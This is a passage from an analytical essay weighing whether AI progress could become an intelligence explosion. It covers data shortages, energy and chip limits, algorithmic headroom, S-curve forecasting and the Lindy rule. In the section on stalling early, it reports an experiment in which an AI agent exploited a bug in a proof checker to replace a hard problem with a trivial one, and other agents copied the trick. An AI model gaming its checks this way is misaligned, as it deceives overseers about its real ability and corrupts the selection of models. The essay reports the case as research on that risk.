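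The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were good at engineering and bad at judging research. One likely reason is that engineering gives quick, clear feedback. A program passes its tests or fails them, and it is usually easier to check a mathematical answer than to find it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains how AI companies use this kind of feedback to train models. They have a model produce many maths problems, keep the ones whose answers are verified as correct, and train the next model on those. In reinforcement learning, the model practises in a simulated environment that rewards success automatically. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, mastered chess this way in four hours.

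Mathematics and code also had plenty of material to start from. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, lvwerra credits most of the progress in mathematics to better datasets and less to bigger models. The developers of one maths model, Qwen2.5-Math, collected up to a trillion tokens, some of them synthetic (written by AI).

Most other fields don't have such data. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, explains that the text of a program is the work itself, whereas most writing about other jobs only describes the work or gives advice. He compares training on such writing to learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. DePue writes in *A Stargate for Data* that much other knowledge "lives only inside organizations, the physical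 world, or just in people's heads". *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* raises the same problem for projects that last months, since AI would need data from such projects to learn to run them reliably.

Research is hard to judge because it can take months to find out whether an idea was good, and experts may disagree even then. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI reviewer were reliable, companies could use reinforcement learning to train agents to satisfy it. Their AI reviewers rejected both of the agents' drafts, but both were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

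### Whether AI can make its own data

Forethought's essay on data distinguishes between AI companies needing more of the kind of data they already have, needing better data, and needing data on skills their current datasets don't cover. It considers the first kind of shortage unlikely to block a software explosion, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment and better algorithms need less data to reach a given level of performance.

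Better data will be harder to get once AI surpasses people. Companies can now pay experts to demonstrate their work, but an AI that is better than the best experts will have nobody left to copy. It will have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. It can also train on tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check.

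The third shortage appears when AI invents new research techniques. Today's models learned about current techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. No such material exists for a new technique, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, because models need far more examples than people do. AI would have to write many varied examples or invent a way to learn from fewer. The essay calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

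It predicts that these problems would slow an explosion without preventing acceleration, because they should make every step harder by about the same amount. If each doubling took 1.5 times as long in the accelerating example from Jones's equation, the first three would take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, and the whole series would end after 5.1 years instead of 3.4. The argument is correct if this multiplier stays constant. To stop the acceleration in this example, the multiplier would have to grow by more than 41% with each doubling. It might grow somewhat, since AI would be moving further from anything people had written about, but no one has measured this.

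A bigger worry is that better data may account for much of past software progress. If so, and if good data is harder to produce above human level, the estimates of r are too high. Forethought replies that training data in many areas is already close in quality to the best human work. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small.

The argument so far concerns only AI research, but superintelligence covers far more. Forethought expects automated researchers to reach it by inventing a learning algorithm that needs no more data than people do. The same learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is possible. With an algorithm that efficient, companies could gather enough data on other jobs within a few months.

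Reed doubts this because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Even an algorithm that learns a thousand times more from each example needs examples to learn from. Simulations can't supply them if nobody in the data centre knows what counts as success. Even in programming, according to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard test. In business and politics, the right answer may depend on how customers or voters react, which nobody can know in advance. Reed therefore expects AI to become superintelligent in most fields only after companies have started using it there.

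Building more simulated environments also takes scarce experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds such environments for AI companies. He told Transformer that his work on defending models against malicious instructions needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and that only a limited number of the best are available to hire. He said companies that rush will "just produce slop".

I find Reed's argument stronger against rapid superintelligence in every field than against rapid progress in AI research. An AI company can watch its own research, see where its agents go wrong and test whether they have improved. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between "narrow" capabilities, such as finding better algorithms, and the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. But Forethought concedes that a lack of data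 on research judgement could delay the automation of AI research, and Reed told Transformer that he expects this to slow an explosion too.

Forethought and Reed disagree mainly about whether a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would work everywhere else. Forethought points out that researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also worked for images and sound. Reed answers that evolution shaped human learning on a wide range of real problems, which automated researchers in a data centre wouldn't have. If Forethought is right, collecting the data for most other jobs would add a few months. Reed thinks the delays would total several years.

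## How far above human level the limits lie

Collecting data on every profession might take months or years, but that delay doesn't determine how good AI could eventually get. Some limit must exist. Superintelligence would be impossible if that limit lay just above the best human researchers, but if the best possible software were a trillion times as efficient as today's, the limit would hardly affect a forecast for the next few years.

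Toby Ord's Forethought paper distinguishes six kinds of limit on AI progress. Progress could reach the limits of intelligence itself, energy and matter, silicon chips, neural networks or training data. It could also stall before any of these because of weaknesses in the AI system that started the process.

### What no intelligence could do

Even a perfect reasoner would lose some games, because the rules can favour one side so heavily that the other cannot win. It would need experiments to learn facts it couldn't work out by reasoning. It also couldn't forecast a chaotic system, such as the weather, far ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a reliable forecast by only 20 days.

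Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add limits from physics and computer science in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level. For example, nobody could build a computer large enough to play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many positions. But a program can play extremely well without being perfect. They therefore doubt that we can use such limits to work out whether AI could do something specific, such as cure ageing.

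They also describe a ceiling on intelligence as a whole. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance on every task a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple tasks. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of its surroundings, treats simpler ones as more likely, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. This ceiling is well defined, but no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, so nobody can say how far below it people are.

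### Chollet's objection

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to treating intelligence as a "brain in jar" that could grow without limit regardless of its situation. He argued that all the intelligent systems we know are specialised, including people, who are good at being human. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to use its limbs, and children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

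Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He pointed out that "all possible problems" includes worlds without patterns, where a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. Our world has patterns, and in it some methods work in many more situations than others.

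Suppose one program always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails the chance of heads is (M+1)/(M+N+2). After four heads and no tails, that is five in six. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the second program will be almost as accurate as the first after a couple of hundred tosses. But it can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, which the first program never will. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person notices the pattern, while the second program only learns that a third of the tosses are heads. The theorem gives no reason to think that people are the most general learners possible.

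Yudkowsky's best example for the environment is the board game Go. Human players learn from many recorded games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, had neither, but it became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days. Centuries of human practice had therefore not reached the limit of how well Go can be played.

Go is an unusually easy case, though. Its rules describe the environment completely, so a program can generate as many games as it needs. Nobody has a simulator like that for medicine or politics. Chollet's point about the environment therefore supports slower progress, since AI can learn some things only as fast as real-world experience becomes available, but it doesn't show that the limit is near human level. His point is also weaker for AI research, where most of the environment is software, although experiments still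 need chips.

### Prediction and data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used statistics to reach a conclusion similar to Chollet's. He argued that getting more intelligent means partly getting better at prediction, and asked how far an AI could improve its predictions by modifying itself. In Bayesian statistics, a predictor starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for different hypotheses, and updates it as data come in. Benthall considered four ways to improve:

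- The AI could calculate the update more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior. By definition, though, the prior is what it assumes before seeing any data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- It could get better data. These have no upper bound, but it has to collect them from the outside world.

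The first two limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far away they are. AIXI updates perfectly over every computable hypothesis, which no computer can do, so there could be enormous room for better approximations. His argument also concerns an AI that changes only itself, while an AI company can buy chips and collect data. The company can also try many network designs and keep the ones that predict best. These designs work like priors because they make some patterns easier to learn than others.

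Benthall's other argument is about the rate of improvement. He starts with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard the system is to improve. If O rises in proportion to I and R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year.

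Fixed yearly gains are much slower than an explosion, but they don't stop at any ceiling. If *I* measures research labour and no effort is duplicated, this case corresponds to a returns parameter *r* of 0.5 in Jones's equation. Most estimates that don't correct for scarce computing power are higher, but a large correction could bring *r* that low. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive.

### Energy and chips

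Physics provides firmer numbers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, starts with energy, estimating that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when the note came out and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude. After that, AI would have to expand to other stars for more energy, which Ord expects to be slow. Cost or politics could stop the growth long before then.

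The energy matters only for the computing it can power. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much computing CMOS, the silicon technology in current chips, could do per joule. They started from Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, a joule is enough for at most about 3×10²⁰ erasures.

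To store bits reliably, real transistors need perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Ho and colleagues then counted the transistors needed to multiply two four-bit numbers. The smallest practical circuit has about 300, of which about 30 switch in each multiplication. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number that switch to 3,000. If we count only the energy for switching, the limit is between 3×10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ operations per joule, so even this part of the estimate is uncertain by a factor of more than 3,000.

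Chips also use energy to move data along wires, probably more now than they use for switching. The energy depends on the wires' capacitance, the amount of charge they hold at a given voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has hardly fallen in ten to twenty years, and better insulation is unlikely to reduce it more than fourfold. After accounting for the wires and leaking current, Ho and colleagues estimated a limit of 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They intended the estimate to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Graphics chips had been doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

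Other kinds of chip could go further. Forethought assumes that an operation on eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which gives a Landauer limit of 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule, about six and a half orders of magnitude above 2025 chips. This limit is probably too high for ordinary computing because it leaves out the extra energy that Ho and colleagues think reliable storage needs. Including that energy would lower the limit by one or two orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could in principle exceed Landauer's limit because it avoids erasing information, but it would require a very different kind of chip.

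### How much better algorithms could get

Software has the most estimated room to improve, but the evidence for its estimate is the weakest. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, and projected that training GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, people learn 100,000 times as efficiently as that model would, so algorithms could become at least that much more efficient.

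The human brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives studying, often from poor material, and they have to share what they know through language. The brain also evolved within biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that removing these limitations would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, or 30 to 50 doublings.

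| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude remaining |
|---|---|
| Software | 9–15 (midpoint 12) |
| Chip efficiency, with current silicon technology | about 2 |
| Chip efficiency, up to Landauer's limit | about 6, including the 2 above |
| More chips, using energy available on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | about 9 more |

If all of this were achievable, effective compute could rise by about 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth, or 32 with all the sun's energy.

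The first five orders of magnitude for software depend on how many operations the brain performs and how useful each one is, and both are uncertain. They also assume that the projected GPT-6 would be roughly as capable as a person. If it were much more capable, some of the additional computing would have gone toward that ability instead of being wasted, so less room for improvement would remain. The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which produced brains that were already good at learning. Finding an algorithm as efficient as the brain could therefore be harder than the comparison suggests, though the limit is no lower, since such an algorithm is clearly possible.

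The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come mainly from people's guesses. In an online comment on the paper, one author called the estimated limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should have been much wider. The companion paper by Davidson and colleagues puts software headroom at about 13 orders instead of 12, a negligible difference given this uncertainty.

Even so, matching the brain's efficiency would provide the five orders of magnitude in Aschenbrenner's forecast. A limit on algorithms would prevent the intelligence explosion he predicts only if the comparison with the brain is badly wrong, or if AI can't get close to the brain's efficiency. Those gains could still take much longer than a year.

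These gains in effective compute would also improve ability less than their size suggests. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 13 orders of magnitude would produce about four jumps in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, if the recent relationship between computing and capability continues.

### Limits of current AI

Computing efficiency might also be the wrong thing to measure. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current AI systems good at everything. They might stop improving at tasks where no program can check the answer, and the gaps in training data that Reed describes could limit them in a similar way.

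Genewein and colleagues give a more general reason why one type of algorithm might stop improving. Every practical learning method has built-in assumptions that make learning easier by ruling out some solutions. If the right solution is among those ruled out, the method won't find it, even with more computing power.

Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, suggests a specific ceiling that he calls the "abstraction barrier". AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not invent new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model would discover general relativity if developers trained it on just as much text but limited the scientific content to what people knew before Newton. They classify AI's successes so far, including new theorems and protein structures, as discoveries within concepts people had already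 developed.

This could be an important limit, but the thought experiment is too demanding to show that the limit lies near human level. No individual with only pre-Newtonian knowledge would have discovered general relativity either. The discovery took many people, over generations, and a lot of observation. A fairer test would give a large group of AI systems comparable time and a way to run experiments.

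### Stalling early

Self-improvement could also fail before reaching any of these limits. An AI system might become so large or complicated that its successors struggle to improve it. Genewein and colleagues consider a lack of good tests one of the most plausible obstacles. Developers can't compare AI with human experts once it is better than all of them, and an AI that tries hard enough to get a high score may exploit mistakes in the test.

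They describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some of the rest objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If a company chose its next model by scores like these, it might select for cheating instead of mathematical ability.

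Poor tests seem the most plausible reason for progress to stop near human level, because people lose the ability to check the work themselves at that point. Physical limits are much further away. But developers can repair tests, and better AI can help them find the mistakes. Poor tests would stop progress only if the difficulty of checking AI's work grew faster than AI's ability to check it. Otherwise they would just slow it down.

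### Four routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do the work at least ten times faster. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence that companies could follow at the same time. The last column of the table distinguishes a ceiling from a slower climb.

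| Route | Main obstacles | Possible solutions | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing, data and larger models | Shortages of good data, money and energy; slow connections between chips | AI-generated data, simulations, income from AI | Mostly a slower climb, with a ceiling if current algorithms can't go far enough |
| New types of algorithm | Nobody can predict when researchers will find them | AI help with research | An unknown delay, after which the ceiling may be higher |
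| Large groups of AI systems | Poor coordination; similar systems that add little to one another; errors that spread | Specialisation and better organisation | A ceiling on tasks where a group does no better than one member |
| Recursive self-improvement | Harder ideas, unreliable tests, slow experiments | More AI researchers, automated testing | A slower climb, or an early stall if the tests fail |

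Regulation or a public backlash could slow all four. Genewein and colleagues treat each obstacle as an open research question and don't estimate how likely it is to matter.

They do think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human level, at least if we count groups of AI systems. Developers can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, run it faster and let the copies share new knowledge. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year: 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms. After three years at that rate, developers could run about a thousand times as many copies of a given system. So a limit on each copy's ability wouldn't hold the whole group to the same level, although nobody knows how much a large group of nearly identical copies could achieve.

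They use the same reasoning to answer Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. Chip research needed 18 times as many people, who take years to train, but a company could start 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work. They acknowledge that the AI researchers would still have to run experiments, some of which depend on chemical reactions or other physical processes that AI can't speed up.

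Such experiments could keep progress linear, as in Ord's case where each round adds a fixed amount and can't be shortened. This is a bigger problem for new chip technology, biology and other physical sciences than for software, where researchers can run most of their experiments on computers.

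## Whether anyone can tell when a growth trend will flatten

Estimates of how much AI can still improve span too many orders of magnitude to predict when progress will slow. Fitting an S-curve to past results and extending it until it flattens hardly works as a way to find the ceiling before growth reaches the curve's midpoint.

### Fitting an S-curve

The simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, follows the equation

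dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Here y is the growing quantity, k is its initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. The term in brackets slows the growth. It is close to 1 while y is far below L, so growth starts out almost exponential, and it falls to a half at the midpoint, where y is half of L. If y starts at 1, the solution is

y(t) = L / (1 + (L − 1)·e^(−kt))

Suppose y initially doubles every year.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
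|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After four years, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is only 1.5% below the one with no ceiling. Someone who knows the starting value and the growth rate exactly, and measures 15.8 after four years, would calculate a ceiling of about 1,200. A measurement of 15, about 5% lower, would give a ceiling of 225, and a measurement of 16 would give no ceiling. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the growth rate too, which makes the ceiling even harder to estimate, because growth of 97% a year with no ceiling would also produce 15 after four years.

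Real limits don't have to follow the logistic equation either. Anders Sandberg, who drew up the list of seven possible limits on an intelligence explosion, later studied this problem with Armstrong and other colleagues. Their 2021 paper, *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describes growth that stays purely exponential up to half its ceiling and only then slows. Before the slowdown, even unlimited error-free measurements would fit a ceiling of 1,000 exactly as well as a ceiling of a million. A shortage of electricity for data centres could act like this, because it has no effect until demand reaches supply. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an essay version of the same argument, gives the example of a new technology whose first customers are all enthusiasts. If other people behave differently, early sales can't be used to predict when the market will be full.

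Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, tested how much data an accurate fit needs when the model is right. They simulated an epidemic with a final size of 20,000 cases, added random noise in 500 different ways, and fitted an S-curve to the first 20 observations, the first 30, and so on up to 90. Of the three numbers they estimated, the final size was the least certain. With noisy data, its uncertainty could grow as the epidemic began to slow, and it dropped sharply only once they included observations from after the curve's midpoint, when new cases peak. In a similar test, Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, needed even more data. Her fit was still wrong with more than 40 points, well into the straight middle part of the curve, and became right only when the points began to level off.

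The forecasts also tend to predict the flattening too early. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, so such a fit predicts that growth will stop at about twice the current level, whatever that level is.

### The record of predicted plateaus

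Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected some failed forecasts of when growth would flatten in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He agrees that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, but complains that forecasters keep expecting the bend to come just when they are making the forecast.

His best-documented example is solar power. He attributes the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Auke Hoekstra, a researcher in Eindhoven, compared the forecasts with what happened and found that every edition since 2002 had assumed the industry would "hardly grow or even contract", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017). In early 2016, according to ScienceAlert, the IEA projected 50 gigawatts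 of new solar capacity a year, with growth levelling out in 2017. Two years later, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the agency's baseline scenario had yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised the starting point each year to match the latest data but never seemed to adjust the trend.

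Alexander is right about solar, with two qualifications. The IEA's scenarios depended on assumptions about government policy, not on a fitted S-curve. And because the IEA projected flat yearly additions, it was predicting steady growth in total capacity and missed the acceleration. Bias against solar can't explain the whole error, because Greenpeace's projections were also too low, according to a guest post for Carbon Brief.

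Alexander supports his example of birth rates with a graph showing that the United Nations repeatedly projected a levelling off in countries where the rates kept falling. He adds that South Korea's rate may finally have levelled off last year, while Colombia's and Chile's are still declining.

Sandberg and colleagues describe cases where people did rely on S-curves. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that Covid would peak that October, with about 14 million total infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was already at least ten times as high. Forecasts that world oil production was about to peak have failed for decades, even though oil is finite and there is plenty of data on it.

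These examples are all of plateaus that came late or haven't come, so they can't show how often that happens. Many trends did flatten. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since more than halved, so the 1960 model that predicted an infinite population made the opposite of the IEA's mistake. Alexander himself mentions the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine but has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used the same method to predict that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970 and stayed below that level until the shale boom decades later, but world production kept rising.

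Population also shows that the forecast "the trend will continue" depends on which trend is extended. Population growth slowed in large part because birth rates fell, a decline the United Nations kept underestimating. Extrapolating the fall in birth rates would have predicted the slowdown that extrapolating population growth would have missed.

### An S-curve for AI

Alexander's favourite example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), a preprint by Ge and colleagues at the Wharton School. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025.

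That date depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the simple S-curve to the time horizon itself. On that scale, a 10% error for a model with a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while a hundredfold error for a model with a two-second horizon is only about three minutes. The newest models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and over a short period their progress looks like a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve. The S-curve had about a twelfth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They also tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

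Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. But the conference version of their paper has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* was too quick to claim that these models showed the exponential trend was continuing and effectively debunked the paper. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, pointed out that some METR staff suspected noise in the very high result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. The length of task it could complete 80% of the time was roughly in line with earlier models.

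Later results were more damaging to the case for a logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025. METR kept adding models to its chart until Claude Mythos in May 2026, and the chart still shows exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) do not dispute that growth in their reanalysis of the data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Even with a doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have tripled between June 2025 and May 2026, whereas the logistic curve can never rise above twice its June 2025 level.

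Nguyen and Fithian question what the time horizon measures. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend on METR's chart could speed up or slow down because of where the models are on this scale, even if the pace of research stays the same.

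Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well curves predicted later results, which is a better test than how well they fit past data. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each data set and scored their predictions, mainly over the following six months. The data sets were METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), Epoch's own general index, a set of mathematics tests and a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had accelerated on all but the last. Two straight lines described the trend best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. None of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the comparison doesn't show how well one would have predicted later results. The acceleration was in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier.

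Still, this result is awkward for the other model Ge and colleagues proposed, in which overall ability is the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve. They proved that such a product can grow for a long time and then plateau when the last technology matures. But in the simplified version they analysed, the percentage growth rate always falls. Their full model avoids this by having reasoning start to contribute partway through, and it predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field better to judge whether one will.

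### The Lindy rule

If the curve doesn't reveal its ceiling and nobody understands what drives the trend, Alexander suggests judging by its age. This is Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again. It assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend of age a will last at least a further t only if that share is no more than a/(a+t). Therefore

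chance of lasting a further t = a/(a+t)

The chance is one half when t equals a. Alexander's example is a stranger who finds a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of another within the hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in a billion. The result is the median time a trend lasts, though he describes it as how long a trend lasts "on average". The average is infinite under this formula because extremely long durations, though unlikely, add so much to it.

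Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It then has a 78% chance of lasting two more years. Other starting dates are just as easy to defend:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of two more years | Chance of five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | 14 | 88% | 74% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 | 78% | 58% |
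| 2023, GPT-4 | 3 | 60% | 38% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 29% |

Alexander's own definition implies that he should measure time from when the trend last changed shape. Epoch found that it changed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Measuring from 2024 would reduce his 78% to 50%.

The estimated chance that a trend will continue also depends on whether its age is measured in years or in doublings. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024 and every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, which makes about 15 doublings since 2019. Two more years at the faster pace would add nearly seven. The chance that the trend lasts that long is 69% if its age is counted in doublings, compared with 78% if it is counted in years.

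The rule also covers any change in the trend, including a speed-up such as an intelligence explosion. So even if 22% were the right chance of a change within two years, it would be the combined chance of a stall or a speed-up. The other 78% would be the chance that progress continues at its current rate, which is much slower than Aschenbrenner forecasts.

### When survival lowers the odds

Under the Lindy rule, the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end soon. By this rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. If it lasts those two years, the chance of it ending in the next two falls to 18%.

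Suppose we know that the ceiling lies within the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute and is equally likely to be at any point in that range. The chance that it lies in the first two orders is 20%. If AI gets through those without hitting it, eight remain, and the chance that it lies in the next two rises to 25%, so the trend is more likely to end soon even though it has continued.

Effective compute has been growing by about one order of magnitude a year, so we can compare the two assumptions directly. The middle row adds a trend that has the same chance of ending each year, however old it is.

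| Chance of ending within two years | Now | After surviving two years | After surviving six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy rule, seven-year-old trend | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| Same chance every year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ceiling anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude | 20% | 25% | 50% |

All three give nearly the same forecast at first, so the choice between them matters little for the next two years. They differ in how the forecast should change if the trend continues. If we have no idea how long such trends last, continued growth is evidence that this is one of the long-lived ones, but if we know an outer limit, continued growth only brings the trend closer to it.

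For AI, we know only a little about the outer limit. Suppose it is equally likely to be ten or twenty orders of magnitude away, and the ceiling is again equally likely to be anywhere up to it. The chance of hitting the ceiling within the next two orders of magnitude is then 15% now, 18% after two more orders of growth and 27% after six. The chance still rises, but more slowly, because continued growth makes the more distant limit more likely.

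### Known mechanisms

Critics of the Lindy rule object that we usually know something about the process behind a trend, and that this knowledge should override a formula based only on the trend's age. For example, nobody would apply the rule to people, because we know roughly how long they live. It would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180 and a day-old baby an even chance of dying by tomorrow.

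Alexander accepts this. He recommends the rule only for "true ignorance" and says the best forecasts come from understanding the process. In his view, forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, but not why larger models keep getting better or whether that might stop. He argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they aren't using the Lindy rule. That is reasonable, but anyone who claims AI will reach that level has the same burden. Under the Lindy rule, a trend dated from 2024 probably won't last another five years.

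The objection is strong when we know what limits the growth and can estimate that limit without relying on the growth curve. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are. If each patient would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, the epidemic starts to shrink once two thirds are immune. Long before the curve bends, doctors can estimate how many others each patient would infect. For the airspeed record, Alexander thinks an engineer could have calculated the engines' limits and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next kind of engine.

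Knowing that a limit exists is much less useful than knowing where it is. Forecasters knew that oil was finite, but not how much of it companies would eventually be able to extract. It is also easy to overlook what could replace the current drivers of a trend. Someone who noticed in 2023 that pretraining was getting too expensive to keep scaling might have predicted a plateau and missed reasoning models. Experts have this problem too. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a writer who works at METR revisited the forecasts for 2026 that she had made on 14 January. Those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later.

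*METR Time Horizons* makes a more useful kind of forecast because it gives a mechanism and a date. It attributes the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 largely to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning. That increase could continue only until reinforcement learning took up a large share of their total computing power, so the post predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by the autumn of 2026, which suggests that the slowdown hadn't reached that company yet, but the forecast also covers 2027.

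The same post gives a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. Continuing to increase computing power at the current rate after 2030 would cost companies trillions of dollars. That estimate comes from prices and budgets, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the capability curve, and it should count for more than how long the trend has lasted. There is no comparable estimate of how long researchers will keep finding better algorithms.

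## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The best evidence on whether AI is already making AI researchers faster comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Its main result is an acceleration factor, the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. With a factor of 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the old pace.

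### METR's assessment of Anthropic

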